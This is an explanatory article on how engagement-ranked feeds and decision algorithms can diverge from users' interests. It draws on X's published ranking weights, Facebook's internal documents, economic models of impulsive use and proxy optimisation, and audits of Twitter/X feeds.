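# Algorithmic systems that act against their users' interests

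## What does it mean for an algorithm to act against its user?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or answers, for a particular person. These systems fill social media feeds, rank search results and hotel listings, and choose what people see on dating and job sites. A decision system is software that sets an outcome for a person, such as a price, a risk score, a ruling on an insurance claim or a place on a job shortlist. The operator is the company or other body that runs the software, and the user is the person who receives the recommendation or is subject to the decision.

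The operator chooses the objective, the quantity that engineers build or train the software to increase. A shopper wants a good kettle at a fair price, and the shop wants revenue. Often the same kettle satisfies both, but when it does not, software that maximises the shop's revenue puts a worse kettle at the top of the page. In ordinary speech, the software then "acts against" the shopper. The phrase does not imply malice, and it leaves open whether a recommender system is an agent in any interesting sense.

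### How ranking works

Social media feeds are a good place to see the machinery, because X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its ranking code. The description that X (2026) posted with its May release sets out the steps. The software first gathers candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across everyone else's posts, in which a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked or muted account. For each post that remains, a model that has learned from users' past behaviour predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it, block its author, report it, and so on. The predictions then go into one number:

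score = sum of (weight × probability of reaction)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X released fuller code in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, calculates each score from about sixty predictions, and shows the user 35 posts.

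Changing the weights can change which post comes first, even when the posts and the user stay the same. In an invented example, an operator ranks two posts using weights that the user never sees. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 3% chance of each. If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, so A comes first. If the operator raises the weight on a reply to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33, so B comes first. The order flips once the reply weight passes 3.5.

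Ten to one is a realistic ratio. In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of other people's reactions. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes therefore misread them. Reports are also very rare, so their probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score at all. A large weight is therefore weak evidence of how much an operator values a reaction, although it still determines which post comes first.

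Operators also keep changing the weights. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that engineers adjusted the weights so often that the company stored them separately from the code. The August 2026 figures are already out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest release, the commentator Mick reports that by December the weight on a like was 0.708 and the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72.

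### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook does not publish its weights, but its internal documents show what happened when it changed them. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook's ranking software counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger response. At the time, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

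The bigger overhaul came in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would favour posts that start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. The announcement gave no weights, but Hagey and Horwitz (2021) later found them in internal documents and reported them in the Wall Street Journal, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" in points: 1 for a like; 5 for a reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation; 30 for a significant comment, a message, a reshare or an RSVP. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to the Post's documents, however, the value of an emoji reaction fell to that of four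 likes in 2018. Either way, emoji reactions counted for much more than likes both before and after the overhaul.

Facebook had two reasons for the change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends, and that he expected time on the site to fall. Inside the company, staff were also worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the platform, but the change had slowed the fall in comments and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse.

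Publishers and politicians adapted quickly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. These claims rest on testimony rather than measurement, and the publishers who complained had often lost traffic. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. According to the internal memos Hagey and Horwitz saw, the ranking also had a benefit, because users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But Facebook's own researchers concluded that weighting reshares heavily had amplified angry voices.

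The angry emoji itself probably had less effect than its fame suggests. According to a 2020 count, users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points per click, it added about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes at one point each, though the angry clicks were concentrated on misinformation and toxic posts.

### The same parts in a decision system

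A decision system also has data about past cases, a predicted quantity, and a rule that turns the prediction into an outcome. For example, a lender might earn £100 on every loan a customer repays and lose £900 on every default. It would then break even at a default risk of 10%, so its rule would refuse anyone whose predicted risk is higher. The lender bases this threshold on its own gains and losses, and leaves out what the loan is worth to the applicant, who may need it to repair the car that gets them to work. The applicant also cannot ignore a refusal the way the user of a feed can scroll past a bad post.

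### Which interests?

"Interest" has at least three readings, and a complaint about an algorithm can be right on one and wrong on another.

Most recommender research infers what people want from what they do, so a person who clicks on something is taken to want it. Economists call this revealed preference. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi observe in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that the standard task of finding the items most relevant to a user is conceptually close to this idea. Researchers can instead ask people what they want, which gives their stated preference. The remaining option is to look at user welfare, which is whether people's lives or purchases go well by standards they would endorse on reflection.

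After Facebook overhauled its feed, comments and daily visits suggested that people wanted the new version, but surveys suggested that many did not. Neither measured well-being, which was the overhaul's announced aim. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, but the ranking software counted the click in the post's favour. Users who followed his advice to state a preference therefore got more of what they had objected to.

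Each reading of a user's interests has a weakness. Behaviour includes things people cannot help, like slowing down to look at a car crash. Survey answers commit people to nothing and may describe the person someone would like to be. Welfare matters most in the end, but it is hard to measure, and an operator that claims to know better than its users what is good for them can use that claim to justify a great deal. Some researchers have proposed recommenders that promote a flourishing life. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, reply that millennia of reflection have not settled what such a life is. The case that a system acts against its user is strongest when the readings agree, as when a traveller pays more for a room that they like less and would not have picked had they seen the alternatives.

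### Against the user, compared with what?

Suppose a traveller choosing alone from a list of two thousand hotels would find a stay worth £40 more to them than it costs. A booking site's top suggestion is worth £60 more than it costs, but it would be worth £75 more if the site ranked hotels purely by how well they suit the traveller. The traveller is therefore £20 better off than with no site and £15 worse off than with the purely fitted ranking. Both figures are correct, but the operator will quote the first and its critics the second.

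A claim of divergence, the gap between what a system does and what would serve its user, needs a baseline. The useful baseline is an alternative that the operator could feasibly have run. Comparing the system with no system at all is usually too generous to the operator, since almost any ranking is better than none, and comparing it with a perfect system is too harsh, because nobody can build one. Researchers often use an alternative that already exists. For example, in the study behind Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared the algorithmic feeds of 715 X users with the same people's "Following" feeds, which contain only accounts they had chosen.

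The same system with one thing changed is an even better comparison. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight on the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and according to one document, activity on the site was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus give no effect sizes, so the gain may have been small. But the change was plainly feasible and, on this account, did the company no harm, which makes it hard to defend giving the emoji weight for the preceding three years.

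People disagree more about whether an alternative is feasible when the operator would lose something by adopting it. In 2020 a Facebook team led by Anna Stepanov proposed removing a boost for posts that the software predicted would be reshared through long chains of people. In early tests, removing the boost for civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Facebook could have given users that feed, but whether it owed it to them depends on how much engagement a company should give up for its users' sake, which experiments can't settle.

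### Failing, and succeeding at something else

A bad recommendation can come from software failing to do what its operator wants, rather than from a conflict of interest between the operator and the user. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Facebook usually suppressed a harmful post by halving its score, which worked on a typical post with a few hundred points. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving those scores still left the posts at the top of the feed, which nobody at Facebook wanted.

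If a dating site's users leave once they have met the right person, a perfect match may be worth less to the site than a nearly perfect one, as Milano and colleagues point out. If the site's software learned to offer nearly perfect matches instead, it would be achieving an objective that the user doesn't share.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Better data and more accurate predictions help a system that is failing at a goal its user shares, but they make things worse when the system's goal conflicts with the user's. For example, a dating site that aims to keep people single could do so more reliably with a more accurate model.

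Facebook's overhaul is hard to classify. The points measured interaction well enough, but Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told the company that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". The system succeeded by its metric but was failing at the purpose Facebook had announced, because the metric was a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for meaningful interaction.

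The risk of losing users limits how long an operator can work against them, but only if users notice the harm and have somewhere better to go. A Facebook employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," which is surely right in extreme cases. In the summer of 2018, however, many Facebook users noticed that their feeds had got worse, and daily use mostly went up.

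### Other people's interests, and three routes to divergence

Others besides the user have legitimate claims on a recommender. Milano and colleagues divide the stakeholders into users, the providers of the items, the system (meaning the platform's own interests) and society at large. X's August 2026 code reflects the interests of all four. Filters for muted words serve the user. One path occasionally lifts a post from a little-known author to around the fifteenth slot, which helps providers. After ranking, another module can reorder posts so that advertisements sit beside suitable content, which serves X. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

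It is therefore sometimes defensible to show a user something other than their best option. Playing one person an untested song may take three minutes of their time and give the system information that benefits thousands of others. A shop that promotes its slow-selling stock also has a legitimate interest, though Milano and colleagues would want that interest written openly into the system's objective. The practice becomes a problem when it leaves the user meaningfully worse off for someone else's benefit and the user has no way of knowing it.

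An algorithm can come to act against its user through engagement targets. The operator uses clicks, replies and time spent as a proxy for what people value, and the software finds material that raises these numbers without providing that value. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Payments and profit margins are a more direct cause, because the operator can gain from the user's loss. If one hotel pays a booking site 20% commission and a better one pays 10%, the site earns more each time a traveller takes the worse room at the same price. The third cause is unintended bias. A hiring model that learns from a firm's past appointments will also learn the prejudices of the managers who made them, and will keep rejecting good applicants whom the firm would have been glad to employ.

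## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

An operator that ranks by engagement assumes that people spend longer on what they value more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which this assumption fails even though the operator wants only its users' welfare. The paper compares the operator to a considerate party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host takes the empty bowl as a sign that the guest wants more, but the guest ate the crisps without quite meaning to, so the refill makes things worse. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

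### A user with two selves

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
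- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on without considering whether to stop.

A visit begins with items that the user wants, each of which brings a net gain of v − W. After each one there is a chance of 1 − q that the reflective self has had enough, so the user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Anything after that is worth nothing to the user and costs W in lost time, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Therefore:

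welfare = max[(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0]

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), if the user visits at all

The zero appears because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the visit to leave the user worse off.

The table shows what happens when v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
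| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | none | none | no visit | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, sessions grow from 11 items to 19 while welfare falls from 9 to 1. At p = 0.92, a visit would bring 11.5 unwanted items on average, which outweighs the gain of 10 from the wanted ones, so the user stays away. In the last row, p is 0.5 again, but the reflective self's interest lasts longer. The session is 21 items long, close to the length in the third row, but welfare is 19 instead of 1. An operator that sees only session lengths can't tell these two users apart.

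If the operator can change only p, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from them. With the numbers above, this happens at p = 10/11, where the session lasts 20 items and the user's welfare is zero. An operator that raised p step by step would see engagement rise with every test until users abruptly quit.

More engagement can leave users worse off even when the operator isn't greedy. The operator in the model would give up engagement to make users happier, but it can observe only their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser add-on written by a well-meaning third party would have the same problem if it re-ranked the feed using the user's activity. Removing advertising would therefore not be enough to close the gap between engagement and users' happiness, although advertising may well widen it.

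### When engagement is a good guide

More impulsive viewing can leave the user better off, because the items people watch impulsively may also be the ones they enjoy. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while W stays at 1 and q at 0.9. Welfare then climbs from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, before falling to zero near p = 0.95. Up to p = 0.68, an operator that raises p to increase engagement also makes its users better off.

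More engagement can also leave a user worse off when impulse plays no part. A learner might need ten short videos with v = 2, which give a welfare of 10. If the operator replaces them with a padded series of twenty with v = 1.2, session length doubles and welfare drops to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when one kind of content is strictly more engaging than another but gives strictly lower welfare, it either has a higher p or holds the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item. Conversely, if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

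An operator could find out which situation it is in by asking users how long they had meant to stay, or by suggesting a break and seeing how many leave. A break makes little difference to people who still want to be there, so if a large share leave, that suggests a high p.

The model is simple. Its items are independent draws from one unchanging pool, whereas a real feed responds to each click. Its users don't form habits, so it leaves out any lasting change a feed makes in a person. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, which someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might dispute. The model doesn't use measurements of p, q and v from an actual platform, so it shows that the gap is possible but not how large it is. Finding its size would require audits of real feeds.

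The model also assumes that the reflective self knows how weak-willed the user is, so nobody in the model opens the app at an expected loss. Someone who believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.92 would open the app expecting a gain of 6 and would lose 1.5 on average.

### Leaving things out of the measure

Session length doesn't measure whether the user wanted to be there. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a system optimises a measure that omits some things people value. In their main example, the designer of a feed cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so they require the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer tells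 the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality.

In an invented example, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system's own measure is still rising, so it keeps shifting resources until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 and diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

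Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much greater than this. Under their conditions, welfare ends up below any level one cares to name, whichever incomplete measure the designer picks. The conditions are demanding:

- The measure always rises when there is more of something it includes, and the system pushes it as high as it will go.
- Resources are scarce enough that moving the world far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each good thing matters less and less relative to its cost as the amount of it grows, given some further technical assumptions.
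- At least one omitted thing can get bad enough. In the invented example diversity and well-being can't go below zero, which limits the damage.

The theorem describes the end of the process, but real operators stop earlier and change their measures. In the example, the first part of the optimisation was good overall for the things the designer cared about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore groups the result with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss if the system leaves the things the measure omits untouched, or if they keep revising the measure to include whatever currently matters most. Revision works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

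Operators revise their measures. X, for example, constantly changes its weights. But a revision protects an omitted value only if somebody notices its decline, and values like community well-being tend to be left out because they are hard to observe.

### If people stay, aren't they better off?

The two-selves model partly supports the idea that people who keep returning to social media by choice must be getting something out of it. In the model, users visit only when they expect to gain, so they are no worse off than they would be with no feed, though they are worse off than they would be with a better one.

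There is also direct evidence that users value these platforms. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, that users wanted substantial payments to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about 90% of users put a positive value on access, according to the researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would pick a price at random and make a real offer only to those whose answers implied they would take it.

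Those payments were for quitting while everyone else stayed on the platform. The researchers next asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university were also being asked to quit, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked students to value a deactivation that covered every participant at their university, including themselves. Rather than needing to be paid, TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. The platform's existence had a negative value for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users.

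On these averages, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if TikTok were gone from campus, but quitting alone would add $55 to that loss, for a total of $79. A user can therefore reasonably keep using TikTok and also wish it would disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it catches even people with perfect self-control. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

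As a check, the researchers also asked about map apps, which people use largely regardless of whether their friends do. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results.

The exact sums may be unreliable. According to the 2023 draft of the study, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and some refused because they didn't want to be cut off while their friends were still online. The sample may therefore be missing the people most attached to the platforms. The Instagram figure is small, and it was $10 in the draft. The sums also don't fit well with the answers to a plain survey question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, though 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer one without Instagram. Students may not resemble other users. Some of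 the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media.

Even if the true shares are much lower, the experiment undermines the inference that people benefit from a platform because they use it. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the students were valuing a platform's existence rather than comparing feeds. Bursztyn and colleagues do note that the trap gives operators a perverse incentive to raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away. For instance, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads.

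Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, adds that people would pay far less to use these platforms than they would demand to give them up. This gap is weaker evidence, since people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

### How far to trust regret

Polls seem to agree with the experiment's findings. In one, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the Harris Poll surveyed 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27. Fortune reported that 47% wished TikTok didn't exist and 50% wished the same of X.

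Critics reply that such surveys are unreliable. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* (2026) includes Chris Ferguson's account of a study by Eoin Whelan. Whelan gave 389 people in their early twenties a list of 20 possible regrets about their teenage years. Too much time on social media ranked 13th, well behind not sticking up for oneself, and it did not predict how satisfied they were with life now. People may also describe themselves as addicted because the term is in fashion. The researcher Ian Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that nearly 20% of participants in his study felt addicted to Instagram, but under 2.5% met a clinical scale's criteria for being at risk.

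These are good reasons to distrust a headline about regret, but they barely weaken the idea of a collective trap. If a student joined TikTok because everyone else had, the choice was sensible and the student may have nothing to regret. Participants in the experiment also answered questions about money, knowing they might really have to pay or give up an account.

Regret bears more directly on the two-selves model, because we would expect users to regret the unwanted items at the end of a session. Asking about particular sessions is more helpful here than asking about whole years. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Scroll Again* that regret is a better sign of problematic use than screen time is. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 Android users for a week, capturing their screens every five seconds and asking them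 each evening which sessions they regretted. Participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and content that an algorithm had recommended. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else there over 60% of the time, and they regretted those detours slightly more. The study can suggest where regret arises, but its sample of 17 volunteers is too small to show how common regret is.

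## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

To measure on a real platform the gap between what users engage with and what they want, researchers have to copy a person's feed, work out what a different feed would have shown that person at the same moment, and ask them which posts they would rather have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025) did this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company.

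### The Twitter audit

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online panel, all of whom said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these posts, about twenty in all, in shuffled order. For each one, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author sounded, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. If they marked a post as political, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

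People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows furious commentators will see angry posts in any feed. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one for the same person separates what the ranking added from what the person had already chosen. But the comparison can't show whether the person wanted the posts that the ranking picked out. A user might follow a newspaper and like its angriest columns best, in which case a ranking that favors them serves that user. The question about each post was meant to account for this possibility.

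Ranking increased the anger in people's feeds. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title, 62% of the political posts in ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in chronological feeds, and 46% expressed hostility towards the poster's political opponents, compared with 38%. Across all posts, expressed anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical post's rating is from the average). Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and thought worse of their political opponents, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and calmer, because a company that tests its feed for repeat visits should end up with a pleasant one. People felt slightly happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

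Users said they wanted posts from Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Neither difference is large, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked posts a third way, by what users said they wanted. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the drop in partisanship came from showing users fewer posts from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards the other side.

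Twitter's engagement ranking, by contrast, raised the share of political posts written by the reader's opponents to 16%, from 11% in the chronological feeds. The share from the reader's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%. In this sample, engagement ranking did not put people in a political bubble, but a feed based on what they asked for might have.

The bubble may be avoidable. Posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they removed much of the hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. They also had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained them.

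Participants may have given the respectable answer about angry politics rather than the true one, but people trying to look good would probably not have asked for a feed that kept insulting their opponents. The sample is a more serious worry, because 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The audit also covered only the first ten posts of each feed at a single moment.

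Some of what the audit found may also be peculiar to Twitter that winter, because few platforms are owned by their most prominent author. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data using a politically balanced group of 376 participants. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological lists of 94 of them and in the ranked feeds of 179.

### Values and replies on X

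In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked a less direct question about the same platform. Eighteen months later, in September and October 2024, they compared the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 Americans, who also filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. From these labels, the researchers estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, and compared that ordering with each person's own. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

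| Participants' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the For You feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values they thought the feed promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

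People follow accounts that moderately suit their values. X then promoted to Democrats the posts from those accounts that suited their values less, while for Republicans the relationship between a post's promotion and its fit with their values was close to zero in both studies. The feed favoured posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Participants in both parties thought the feed suited them better than it did.

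Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts they want to argue with. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post about tradition, the software may treat the reply as a sign of interest and show more such posts, which the user then argues with too.

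The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers could analyse only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, so if that share holds for the analysed events, the two correlations for replies, both close to zero, rest on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally, with more data. Popular accounts have been less careful. Stanford HAI told readers that users engage more with content they disagree with, but participants' likes and reposts, which made up nearly all of their recorded engagement, went to posts that fitted their values.

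Values are also an indirect guide to what people want to read. Someone who values caring more than security may still want news about a burglary in their street. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein speculated to 404 Media that many people care about seeing a diverse range of posts, even though diversity may not be one of the 19 values. Epstein also called a feed in which everything matches the user's values "a very scary and dark reality". Asking users plainly about each post, as Milli did, is a better way to learn what they want from a feed, although Epstein's sample is closer to the American population.

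In a public reply to the study, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that X had once set its ranking to favour replies, but wrote, "This is no longer true." Bier said that the model that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to provoke), and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. X therefore gave predicted replies on friends' posts a "15x boost" in July 2026, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. When the change came in, Bier complained that the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", Engadget reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

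Bier gave no data for the improvement. Bier's admission about replies is stronger evidence, because Bier could see how the system behaved and had little reason to invent a fault in it. The admission supports the researchers' explanation better than their own set of about 65 replies does.

However, "no longer true" is too strong. In the August weights, which came after the change, an ordinary reply still counted ten times as much as a like. Mick reports that a reply between people who follow each other earns 20 points, which suggests that X added 15 to the usual 5 rather than multiplying by 15. Friends' posts now have an advantage over strangers' posts, but arguing with a stranger still earns the stranger's post points. By December, X's code also included labels for posts that fish for replies, and X said that predicted replies to those posts would not count, but Mick could not confirm that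 this part was running.

### Taking things out of the feed

Both audits describe what a feed contains but not what users do when it changes, which an operator would want to know before changing it.

In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues persuaded 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. One of the researchers reported in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that users in this group spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

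An operator that maximises engagement therefore has a reason to leave toxic posts in place. It is harder to tell whether users were worse off without them, since people may leave a site sooner because they miss something or because nothing is keeping them there. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. On this measure, some toxic posts lowered welfare and others did not. Where toxic posts lowered welfare, the results matched the two-selves model's prediction of more clicking and a worse experience.

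*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar split. People were more likely to follow recommendations for what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was better spent with recommendations for what they ideally wanted.

The extension hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, so it must have removed plenty that most readers would not have minded. Some of the 9% may reflect people missing ordinary heated conversation. A gentler change might reduce engagement less. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed, instead of hiding them, did not reduce likes and shares.

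*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024) reports a far larger experiment, which removed personalisation altogether for some users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok with nearly 200 million users. One million randomly chosen users got random posts instead of their personalised feeds, while four million others kept the usual ranking. Kalra focused on toxic political posts, mainly attacks on India's Muslim minority. In the first month, the treated users saw 27% fewer of these posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform, or about five minutes a day.

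Part of the drop in views of toxic posts came from people viewing fewer posts overall. Users with the normal feed saw an average of 247 posts in the month, and treated users saw 35 fewer, or about 14%. Based on these averages, the toxic share of the posts people viewed fell by only about 15%.

The treated users also shared an 18% larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see. This increase came mainly from people who had seen the most toxic content beforehand. They searched for what the feed no longer showed them, and many spent more time on other platforms. Kalra later surveyed about 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

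Some users plainly went looking for hateful content, which counts against the view that feeds push it on people who would otherwise have no use for it. The experiment is weaker evidence that people are content with engagement ranking, because few would choose a random feed over one built around their interests. The 35% fall shows that users value personalisation much more than a random feed, but the experiment did not include a feed based on what they said they wanted.

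### Users' own choices

Other researchers have argued that critics blame ranking for what users do themselves. Later studies of YouTube, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than through the step-by-step recommendations that critics had worried about. On Twitter, Efstratiou and colleagues found that chronological feeds were more sorted by party than ranked feeds, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no sorting. People's own choice of accounts therefore separated left from right more than the ranking software did.

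Efstratiou and colleagues also examined why right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feeds of Democrats, Republicans and people who were neither. The gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. The analysis is descriptive and can't establish causes, but it is consistent with an engagement ranking that rewards provocation from any side, at a time when the right was posting more of it. If that explanation is right, the ranking would not be politically biased, but it would still be no better at giving users the posts they want.

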